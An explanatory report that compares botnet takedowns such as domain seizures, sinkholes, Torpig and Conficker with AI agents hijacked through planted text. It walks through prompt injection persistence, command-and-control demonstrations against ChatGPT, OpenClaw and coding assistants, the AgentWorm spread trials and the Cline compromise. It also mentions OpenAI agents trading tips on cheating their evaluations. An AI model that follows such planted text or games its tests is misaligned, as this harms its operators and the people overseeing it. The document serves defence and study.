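# Botnet takedown methods and AI agents that take orders from ordinary text

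## How botnets and AI agents receive their orders

A botnet is a set of computers infected with malicious software and directed together by someone who does not own them. Each computer is a bot. The person or group that sends the orders is the controller, and the channel that carries orders out and results back is the command and control channel, or C2. A takedown is a coordinated attempt to stop a botnet from working. For two decades, police, technology companies and researchers have mostly aimed their takedowns at the C2 channel.

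An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read pages, run programs or send messages as well as answer questions. It takes instructions in ordinary text, so a stranger who can get text in front of it can sometimes direct it without installing anything on the machine. How far botnet takedown methods apply to AI agents depends on how each kind of network gets its orders.

### What a botnet is for

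Controllers want botnets because many ordinary machines acting at once can do things that one powerful machine cannot. The most common use is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which the bots flood a website or network with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets built largely for this purpose. According to the Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, their controllers had hijacked more than three million devices, most of them video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. The controllers also sold access to the devices to other criminals, and the attackers sometimes demanded payment from their victims.

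Other botnets send spam or steal. Sality, which dates from 2003, was used to steal cryptocurrency and carry out attacks, and the owners of the infected computers typically did not know about the infection, according to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

### How a bot finds its controller

Every device on the internet has a numerical IP address, such as 192.0.43.7. These numbers are hard to remember, so people use domain names, and the domain name system (DNS) looks up the number for each name. *The Domain Name System* by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names worldwide, compares the DNS to an address book. Companies called registrars sell the right to use a name, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com.

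In the simplest botnet, the controller writes one or more domain names into the malicious software. An infected machine looks up the name, connects to the server at the address it gets back, and collects its orders, which are short coded commands from a fixed list. The name matters more to the controller than the server, because if a hosting company removes the server, the controller can rent another and point the same name at it. The bots then connect to the new server without any change to their software.

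But a domain name works only as long as a registrar and a registry allow it to. This makes it a chokepoint, something a network needs that few parties control, so those parties can stop the network. In 2009, investigators used this chokepoint against the Mariposa botnet, which had about 600,000 bots. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes how they first worked out which domain names the bots used, then took those names over with the help of registrars in several countries. They pointed the names at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic infected machines meant for their controller. The bots kept contacting the sinkhole but received no orders. Mariposa's controllers then bribed a registrar to return some control to them, so the takedown depended on the honesty of the people who controlled the names.

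A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server and doesn't depend on any single domain name. Each bot stores the addresses of some of the others and forwards commands to them, so an order released at one point spreads through the network. Muncaster (2026), in *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*, reports that Sality, which works this way, had probably been running for more than twenty years when a US-led operation disrupted it. Such networks are harder to build and manage, though, and Nadji and colleagues thought this was probably why most botnets of their day still relied on domain names. The two designs can also overlap. To disrupt Sality, the authorities seized domains and interfered with the links between the bots.

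### What an AI agent reads

An agent operator is the person or company that legitimately runs an agent. The operator writes standing instructions for it, a user gives it a task, and a program joins these into one long text and passes it to a language model, which produces a continuation. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again. The program repeats this until the task is done. The model may be run by a model provider, a company that sells access to it over the internet, or it may be an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

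The text a model works from soon contains much that neither the operator nor the user wrote. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that repairs software. In the prompt, *p*, the developer tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it. Anyone can file the report, *d*. The program appends the report to the prompt, and the model computes its answer, *F(p‖d)*, from the combined string. Any instruction a stranger adds to the report therefore reaches the model in the same string as the developer's.

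Prompt injection is text that an agent finds in the material it reads and treats as an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) distinguishes a direct form, where the attacker is the user typing to the model, from an indirect form, where the attacker plants text in a page, document or email and the user is the victim. The indirect form matters more for botnets because one planted page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it. Continuing to steer agents through planted text is usually called natural-language command and control (C2), because the agents follow ordinary sentences instead of coded commands in a fixed protocol.

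An AI agent's tools make it useful to an attacker. According to MITRE's *AI Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, agents can often run commands on a computer, reach the internet and use other services around them. The controller of an older botnet first had to get software with those abilities onto the machine.

### Why a model does not reliably tell instructions from data

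Engineers have met this kind of problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a channel callers could not reach, a redesign that was standard by the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for a name or address. Programmers can prevent this completely by setting the query's commands in advance, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command.

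The database remedy works because SQL, the language of the commands, has a strict grammar, and a program can tell by rule which part is code. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point that natural language has no grammar of that kind, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes a step further down. In David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*|

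 the explanation is that a model has no separate category for instructions or for data. It has only a next token, a word or piece of a word, to predict from the text so far. A recruiter's model that scores CVs may therefore act on a line hidden in a CV that tells it to approve the candidate.

Developers can use separators, labels or warnings to mark text that comes from outside. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practices that don't create a hard boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that a passage's style affected this more than its label did. The models represented text that sounded like a user's request as one, even when it was labeled as tool output. The degree of confusion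 predicted whether an attack would succeed.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version. They consider models that turn trusted and untrusted text into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, process them together, and let the result decide privileged acts such as using a tool. Suppose someone sees one vector and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

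P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word like "write" gets the same vector whoever typed it. Deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the words around it, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it, and the argument is weaker there. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways. From this they conclude that no such model can guarantee that its privileged decisions will stay the same when only the encoding of outside text changes.

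The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often attacks work in practice. It does not apply where a program outside the model decides which tools the agent may use. David C recommends such safeguards and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider may always be able to trick into acting for them. Even a perfect separation would leave gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows no outside instructions but still passes false outside data to one of its tools.

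### Four questions for anyone trying to stop a network

The way to stop a network of bots or agents depends on where it looks for orders, how it checks that an order is genuine, what it needs to run, and who owns the machines. These factors are quite different for a botnet with one central server and an agent that reads a web page.

A bot looks for orders at the domain names in its software, and an analyst with a copy of the software can often list them. An AI agent receives planted orders without looking for them, when it opens a page that its task calls for. The page may well belong to a respectable site with thousands of other users, so seizing the whole domain would do a lot of damage, but the site's owner can delete the planted text.

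The simplest bots accept any order from the server at the right domain name. Better-built botnets require a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a defender who seizes the domain name can block orders but cannot forge them. An agent reading a page has no comparable way to check whether an order is genuine. It responds to wording and context, so anyone who can write on the page, including a rival criminal or a defender, can try to give it orders. These attempts are unreliable because the same text may work on an agent once and fail the next time.

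A bot needs only a switched-on computer, an internet connection, and a working domain name with a server behind it. An AI agent needs a language model at every step. If a model provider supplies it, the provider can close the account, a chokepoint that older botnets did not have. No provider can do this if the agent runs on an open-weight model and hardware its operator controls. Every agent also depends on permissions that its operator granted and can withdraw.

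Ownership is the aspect of the agent that looks easiest to deal with. Bots sit on machines belonging to many strangers, most of whom do not know about the infection, and defenders have to find and warn them. The agent has an operator who installed it on purpose and has the right to switch it off. But the operator may not notice the hijacking and will probably want the agent back at work afterwards, so deleting it like malicious software is seldom enough.

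### Three cases that are easy to confuse

An attacker may plant text that hijacks honest users' agents. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* demonstrated this with a tool in March 2026. The agent operators are the victims, and the planted text is the C2 channel.

The controller of an ordinary botnet may use AI to run it. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes one who managed eight infected computers through Google's Gemini, though the computers still took coded commands from a server. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks of several agents.

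Agents may also coordinate in public without a hostile controller. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki to trade tips on cheating in their evaluations. There was no criminal to arrest or hijacked machine to clean, and OpenAI, which ran the agents, had the power to stop them.

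## What has been shown of agents taking orders from text

Someone who finds an AI agent acting on a stranger's text has to work out whether it is one hijacked agent or part of a network. The public evidence on this falls into three kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers hijack agents they set up themselves. In a finding in a real system, researchers show that they can hijack a product in public use, or discover planted text on live websites, but have no evidence of a victim. In a confirmed attack, an outsider has hijacked someone else's agent.

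An attacker gains something like a botnet only through continuing control, where the agent comes back for new orders, as a bot does. A single hijacked action, such as sending one file to a stranger, is over once the agent has done it.

### From a planted web page to a remote-controlled chatbot

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant and plugins for OpenAI's GPT models leak data. Brodt and colleagues included this attack in their review of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that this attack and the two others they list from 2023 left nothing behind that would affect later conversations.

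A chatbot that forgets everything when a conversation ends is hard to control for long. ChatGPT later gained a long-term memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, used this memory to keep control of ChatGPT after hijacking it once, and disclosed the result to OpenAI in October 2024.

Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a demonstration in which a user asks ChatGPT to open a page containing planted text, which makes ChatGPT save a standing instruction in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT keeps returning to GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems in public posts called issues, to read the newest order and carry it out. One order changed the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user, and another made it produce a picture with its image tool. Rehberger had planned for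 one check a day, but for the demonstration he had ChatGPT check at the start of each conversation.

Rehberger could use GitHub to send orders to ChatGPT but not to collect the results, because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can see the server records of ChatGPT's visits. He therefore had the data sent to his own cloud storage account. He did this with the public product, not a copy of it. He recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving a memory, and that ChatGPT stop using tools automatically once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

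### Agent Commander

Rehberger's later tool, Agent Commander, targets agents that can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2024. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and messaging accounts. Rehberger also hijacked two related agents, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw.

The planted text reached Kimi Claw in a document it analysed, NanoClaw on a website it visited, and OpenClaw in an email that nobody had to open. In each case the text left a standing instruction to check in regularly with a server that Rehberger ran. The server gave out tasks in plain language, and the agent worked out how to do them. For example, Embrace The Red shows OpenClaw opening an Outlook inbox, taking a screenshot and uploading it to the server.

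The agents didn't always obey. One discovered the planted instruction while summarising the day's notes. Another stopped following its orders after a while, and some carried out only part of a task. Rehberger expects this to be a problem for attackers, who won't know exactly what a hijacked agent will do.

In a laboratory demonstration, Rehberger used Agent Commander to keep control of agents he had set up himself. The demonstration proves that the method can work, but not how often, because he reports no success rates. He has not released the tool.

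### Where command and control falls in an attack

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for planted text that behaves like malicious software. They divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text gets into the material that the model is reading.
2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something that its training or its operator's instructions forbid, which is often called jailbreaking.
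3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks for files, tools and other agents within its reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive after the first exchange has ended.
5. Command and control: the attacker can send the agent new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or running a program.

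Attacks can skip stages. Many go straight from the first two to the last, and none in the review got through more than five. But command and control requires an agent that keeps the attacker's instructions from one session to the next and can fetch untrusted text from the internet. If either ability is missing, the attacker has to hijack the agent again for each new order.

Planted text persists weakly in an old email or shared document, where it does nothing until a search brings it up again. It persists more strongly in the agent's own memory, where it takes effect every session because the agent reads its memory at the start. About half of the 36 attacks persisted in one of these two ways. In most of these, the attacker had fixed the instructions in advance and could not change them later. For example, an agent might copy every conversation to a stranger for months without receiving a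 second order.

Only two of the 36 attacks had a command and control channel that worked through text. One was Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration. The other was Reprompt, a January 2026 demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot. In Reprompt, the assistant kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server until the session ended.

Several other attacks also ended in remote control, but through an ordinary C2 server. In demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, the planted text made the agent run a program that connected the computer to such a server. After that the controller no longer needed the agent, so the computer would remain a bot even if a defender deleted the planted text and corrected the agent's memory.

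Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, so their figures don't show how common each kind of attack is. The list also mixes research demonstrations with real incidents. In the list, the share of attacks that could spread to other agents or programs rose from none of three in 2023 to three of twelve in 2024 and eight of twenty-one in 2025 and January 2026.

### Recruiting agents through invented names

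An attacker has to reach many agents to build a network. Few agents will read a page planted on an obscure site, and popular sites are harder to tamper with. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined a way around this problem that they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting.

The attack depends on a common mistake by coding assistants. When a user asks an assistant to download a software project and gives only the project's name, the assistant has to supply the full address, including the name of the account that owns the project. For new projects, the model often invents the account name, and different models tend to invent the same names. An attacker who registers one of these names in advance can plant text where assistants will look for the real project.

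Spira and colleagues first measured how often six models invented addresses, using ten recent projects and five old ones, with a further project as a case study. They then tested complete coding assistants, namely Cursor, its command-line version, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. They made 20 attempts with each configuration of each assistant, and counted a success only if the assistant fetched the false project and acted on the text in it. Success rates ranged from 20% to 65%.

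The products differed in how often they took each of the two steps. Windsurf fetched the false project in all 20 attempts but acted on the text in only 13. GitHub Copilot fetched the project in 7 and acted on the text each time.

A similar test covered OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, with ten attempts per configuration. These agents can install "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs for a particular job, and a model can invent the name of a skill as well. The attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts. The percentages are rough because each test had so few attempts, and they describe the models of early 2026.

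This finding comes from products in public use, but it concerns only how an attacker gets in. Spira and colleagues did not build a botnet, but they warn of one made up of computers on which a hijacked agent has installed a bot. An attacker would use plain text to recruit the computers and could then control them through an ordinary C2 channel. The researchers told the companies concerned before publishing and left out details that an attacker could copy.

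### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

An attacker could also let the agents recruit one another. In March 2024, Morris II demonstrated this with email assistants, which copied the planted text into the messages they sent. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unmodified OpenClaw agents, which have wider powers than email assistants and keep their settings when they restart.

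Zhang and colleagues ran several agents on one isolated computer and connected them by a simulated chat channel. The planted text reached an agent through a web page, through a skill, or directly in a message from an infected agent. It told the agent to collect information about its computer, waste computing resources, or fetch further orders from a web address that the attacker controlled. The researchers tested each combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

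A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the planted text in its own settings, carried out the task after a restart, and then passed the text on in a later conversation. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Text planted through skills succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages.

Fetching further orders, the task that amounts to command and control, succeeded in 57% of trials. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the planted text was still in every agent's settings after five restarts.

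Some agents refused to carry out the harmful task but still passed the text on. A defender who looks only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

The attack could spread through up to five further agents, the most that Zhang and colleagues tested. It went furthest when the agents shared a skill or a web address, because the text stayed the same at every step. When each agent had to write the message out again, the wording became vaguer and less commanding, and the average chain ended after three steps. Older malicious software does not have this weakness because it copies itself exactly.

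Zhang and colleagues also estimated what might happen among the roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw agents. In their model, the number of new infections that each infected agent causes per round of contact is

R₀ = k × s

where k is the number of other agents it meets and s is the success rate from the trials. An outbreak grows if R₀ is above 1. With five contacts per round, it is 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every round, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model.

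These figures deserve less weight than the trials because they assume five contacts for every agent and the same model throughout. Real agents may seldom talk to strangers' agents. Switching on OpenClaw's sandbox, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, also stopped the attack completely. But Zhang and colleagues found no such protection switched on in any of the public deployments they examined, and a version of the attack adapted to another system, Hermes Agent, worked about as well.

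AgentWorm is a thorough laboratory demonstration. It supports the claim that text can spread between agents and leave them open to further orders. It is still unknown whether AgentWorm would spread widely outside the laboratory.

### What people have planted on the open web

Demonstrations show what attackers could do. To learn what people are actually doing, several groups have searched the web for planted instructions.

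Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the largest published count of prompt injections online in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program looked for nearly 4,000 known phrases, and reviewers then separated real instructions from articles and lessons about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

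In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% appeared in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Less than 2% appeared in comments and other posts by ordinary users, where an outside controller would find it easiest to write.

The instructions' aims suggest that many operators want to keep out the programs that collect text from their pages. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 told models not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. Another 1,521 were meant to promote a product, website or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

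None of the groups is made up of attempts to keep control of an agent over time. There were a few hundred instructions to contact an outside address or do something similar, but these were traps to expose automated visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether 100 of the instructions worked. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, came from small models reading plain text, a format that removes the signs that an instruction was hidden on the page. In six runs the model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it. The models had no tools to misuse, so these rates don't measure the chance of hijacking a working agent.

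In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion. It found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to turn AI visitors away. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files, which looked like experiments by individual website owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise could represent a small number of pages.

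Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found more serious intentions a month earlier. It describes twelve cases from live websites, each meant to trigger a single action, including pages written to make an agent buy running shoes, send $5,000 to a stranger or delete a database. One site selling a fraudulent product hid 24 separate attempts to persuade an automated reviewer to approve its advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in real use. The security company Forcepoint also reported live examples in April, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

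The scans could miss a network. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and other sites that require a login. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents. The two Common Crawl scans searched for phrases typical of a first attempt to hijack a model, so they are weak evidence about orders to agents that someone already controls.

### Attacks through repository issues

The clearest example of an attack on someone else's agent began with a GitHub issue. Almost anyone can file issues, and companies increasingly use agents to sort them. These agents may have access to passwords and other credentials.

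In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that text in a GitHub issue could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a software project, disguised well enough that a human reviewer might approve it. This was a single action, but its effects could spread to everyone who used the software.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes a similar attack in February 2026 on Cline, the maker of a popular coding assistant. Cline used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort its issues. An unknown person reportedly hijacked the agent with planted text, then exploited a second weakness in Cline's automated systems to obtain the credentials for publishing the company's software. On 17 February that person used the credentials to release a false version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

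LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before the package was withdrawn. Cline cancelled the credentials the same day. The company described OpenClaw as harmless in itself and said it had found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

The false release certainly happened, and Cline withdrew it, but the attacker's route is a reconstruction. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to the title of one issue. It also notes that a researcher, Adnan Khan, had published details of the weakness eight days earlier, after trying to report it and getting no reply.

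The planted text hijacked only one agent, Cline's own, which the attacker used to get credentials. The software then spread through the normal update system. Thousands of people may have received an agent they had not asked for, but these agents did not form a botnet. A download does not guarantee a working agent, and installing an agent does not by itself make it take orders from a stranger.

Two months later, researchers hijacked three more coding tools in a demonstration they called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek names the tools as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers planted orders in the titles, descriptions and comments that these tools read, and obtained access keys and other credentials. *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, in Cyber Security News, cites one of the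 researchers, Aonan Guan, as saying that the whole exchange took place inside GitHub, including the return of the stolen keys.

Despite its name, Comment and Control showed theft through single hijacked actions, not a lasting channel. The attacks used no outside server, which matters to investigators because a company watching its network for connections to suspicious addresses would have seen only normal traffic to GitHub.

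### What the controller still has to own

Four of the demonstrations, all by researchers, show continuing control through text. In each one, the controller needed a resource of their own.

| Demonstration | How long the control could last | Where the orders came from | What the controller had to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Across conversations, through saved memory | Public GitHub issues | A storage account for the returned data |
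| Reprompt, January 2026 | One session | The attacker's server | The server that supplied the orders |
| Agent Commander, March 2026 | Across sessions, through regular check-ins | Rehberger's server | The server for orders and results |
| AgentWorm, 2026 | Across restarts, through saved settings | A web address the attacker controlled | The page at that address |

Only the ChatGPT demonstration delivered its orders entirely through public posts. Even there, closing the storage account would have cut off the stolen data but not the orders. Removing the issues would have stopped new orders but left the old instruction in ChatGPT's memory.

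None of these studies and incident records confirms a large network of hijacked agents steered only by public text. The Cline case is a confirmed attack, but on one agent. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a public wiki, but without a hostile controller. The list by Brodt and colleagues ends in January 2026 and the Google scan in February, so neither would show a network that appeared later.

An investigator should therefore not assume that a hijacked agent gets all its orders from the page containing the planted text. The agent may be checking in with a server or may already have installed an ordinary bot. Either way, there is probably a domain name or address to look for, and the older takedown methods start there.

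## Seizing domains and redirecting traffic to sinkholes

A domain seizure is the transfer of a domain name to the authorities or a trusted party, usually by court order. If bots use the name to find their controller, its new holder can cut off their orders and see which machines try to fetch them. Domain seizures are still in use, and were part of the US-led operation against Sality that Muncaster reported in 2026.

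### Finding the names

Analysts usually start by running a copy of the malicious software on an isolated computer and recording the domain names it looks up. One copy seldom reveals every name the botnet uses, because its controllers replace names as defenders block them. Analysts therefore also use passive DNS, a historical record of which names pointed to which IP addresses. Two names that pointed to the same server in the same week may belong to the same botnet.

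Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza that combines these methods. It takes the known domain names, collects others that pointed to the same servers, and marks those that have a poor reputation or that malware has looked up. It then reruns the malware while making its usual domains appear not to exist. Some programs keep trying the same domains, and others turn to a short list of spares. If a program keeps producing new domains or addresses the whole time it runs, it probably has a backup that a simple seizure won't stop.

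In April 2013 Nadji and colleagues applied rza to 45 active botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking. They found no backup in 25 and a limited list of spare names in 17. Two could generate new names indefinitely, and one had a peer-to-peer backup. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 through the DNS alone.

A shared server suggests, but does not prove, that domains are connected, since a hosting company may keep many unrelated websites on one machine. Someone still has to decide which domains to seize, and seizing more of them raises the risk of cutting off innocent sites.

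### Getting control of the names

*Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to get a domain taken down. A defender can complain to the registrar that the domain's owner has broken the registrar's rules, or ask a court to compel specific registrars and registries to act. Microsoft went to court against five botnets. It sued unnamed defendants for breaking computer laws and infringing its trademarks, and the courts ordered the seizure of hundreds of domains and IP addresses.

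An order from one country's court may not bind every company involved. The Mariposa takedown, for example, needed cooperation from registrars in several countries, and a bribe to a registrar partly undid it.

Redirecting a domain takes only a small technical change. Each domain has a record that lists its name server, which bots use to look up the domain's address. The registrar or registry changes the record to list the defenders' name server, which returns the sinkhole's address. The next time a bot looks up the domain, it connects to the sinkhole.

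A registry can also put a hold on the name so that lookups fail. Holds are less common than sinkholes. Alowaisheq and colleagues found that defenders had sinkholed 608,557 of the 625,692 seized domains they identified. A failed lookup may send a bot to the next name on its list, whereas a sinkhole can keep the bot waiting and record its visits.

### Ten days in control of Torpig

Torpig was a botnet that stole bank and credit card details. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) report how they took it over in January 2009 without a court order. Torpig's bots calculated a new domain name each week from the date, and the controllers often didn't register these names in advance. The researchers worked out the calculation, bought three weeks' worth of names and set up a server.

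The researchers had to answer the bots, because a bot that got no valid reply would move on to a domain the controllers held. They sent only a bare acknowledgement each time and did not change any settings, in case a change had unforeseen effects on an important machine such as a hospital server. At one point a registrar suspended their main domain after an abuse complaint, and the sinkhole kept working only because they had bought a second domain.

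The bots sent the sinkhole whatever they had stolen. Over ten days, this included login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers encrypted the data and worked with internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense to notify victims.

The researchers also used the sinkhole to count the bots. They could tell the machines apart because each Torpig bot sent an identifier based largely on its hard disk. Requests came from 1,247,642 IP addresses but only about 182,800 machines, so counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's size almost sevenfold. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, and one infected machine had 694 addresses in ten days.

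Torpig's bots reported every 20 minutes, which gave their IP addresses little time to change. Over a single hour, the number of addresses was within about 1.3% of the number of bots, so an hourly count of addresses was a good measure of how many bots were online, about 49,000 on average.

The researchers lost control on 4 February. Torpig had reached its victims through Mebroot, another malicious program with its own C2 channel, and the controllers used Mebroot to install a version of Torpig that calculated different domain names. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports that roughly 50,000 infected machines were online at once in November 2009 and describes the botnet as "virtually unscathed". The takeover helped victims and produced an unusually good count of infected machines, but it was not a lasting takedown because the controllers could still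 reach the bots through Mebroot.

### Conficker and the 50,000 names

Torpig's weekly name came from a domain-generation algorithm, which calculates domain names, usually from the date. The bots and their controller all run the same algorithm, and the controller needs to register only one of the names the bots will try. Defenders who work out the algorithm can also predict the names, but they have to block all of them.

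Conficker, a program that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, forced defenders to register domain names in bulk. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a history written from inside ICANN, reports that the first version generated 250 names a day across five endings, such as .com and .org, and the second generated 250 a day across eight. A security company, Support Intelligence, began registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense and pointing them to sinkholes.

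This approach had already failed once. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, the security company FireEye registered the Srizbi botnet's domain names in late 2008 and kept its controllers out for about two weeks. FireEye then could not afford to continue, and the controllers regained the botnet.

In February 2009, analysts found a version of Conficker that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, across 110 top-level domains. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering them all at ordinary prices would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year, while the controllers had needed only an inexpensive change to their software.

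#### What one missed name is worth

The new version did not try every name. According to the security company Symantec, each infected machine picked its own random 500 of the 50,000 and tried them once a day. If the defenders leave one name open, the chance that a given machine tries it that day is

500 / 50,000 = 1%

Suppose they miss one name every day for 30 days. If every machine is online daily and makes a fresh choice each time, the share that reaches the controller at least once is

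1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰ ≈ 26%

The share of machines the controller can reach rises quickly as defenders miss more names. If defenders miss ten names a day, they block 99.98% of the list, but the controller can reach about 10% of the machines in a day and 95% in a month.

Failing to block a single name was worse with the earlier versions. Each machine tried all 250 names, so the controller could use one unblocked name to reach almost every machine online that day. The longer list made each name less useful to the controller, but it gave the defenders 200 times as many names to block.

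Because infected machines choose domain names at random, a defender who sinkholes one of the 50,000 names sees about 1% of the active machines each day. That is enough for a rough estimate of the total but not for a list of victims to notify.

#### Getting the registries to cooperate

The defenders could not solve the problem by buying the domain names, so they asked the registries to block them. Piscitello describes a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February 2009 between ICANN, US law enforcement, security researchers and the registries that run .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. They agreed that researchers would supply a daily list of names and the registries would stop anyone else from registering them. ICANN and the registries quickly settled the question of fees. The wider group of defenders became known as the Conficker Working Group.

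A member of the group recalls in SecurityWeek that blocking 250 names a day was almost manageable by hand. Blocking the 50,000 was harder because 103 of the domain endings belonged to countries or territories, such as .in for India. The registries for these endings generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, so ICANN had to rely on persuasion. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes ICANN staff contacting the registry for each affected ending to ask for help.

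The Rendon Group puts the time available at less than three weeks. Some of the contact details ICANN held were wrong, and some registries refused to act without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a one-day delay can defeat the blocking when the list changes daily. The registries also had to check for names that already belonged to legitimate owners. According to InternetNews's *Conficker*, the registry company Afilias had blocked more than 300,000 names before 1 April and expected the total to pass a million within the year.

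Accounts differ on how complete the blocking was. Nadji and colleagues write that the group registered all 50,000 names each day. Piscitello, who was closer to the work, reports that ICANN staff and group members doubted that every registry would take part in time. The Rendon Group describes the blocking as very successful despite some errors, but adds that nearly a million machines had still moved to the new version.

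That version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, and some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a distraction. Holding a domain name also did not let the defenders command the bots, because Conficker accepted only orders with a valid digital signature.

Most members whom the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the controller from using the botnet, which seems fair. But they did not get rid of the botnet, and millions of machines remained infected. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale. ICANN later set up a faster process for registries that need an exemption from their contracts in an emergency.

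### Measuring what takedowns miss

A controller may keep a botnet going through names the defenders never found. Nadji and colleagues tested for this in three takedowns led by Microsoft. For each one they compared how often computers looked up the names in the takedown with how often they looked up related names:

improvement ratio = median daily lookups of related names / median daily lookups of names in the takedown

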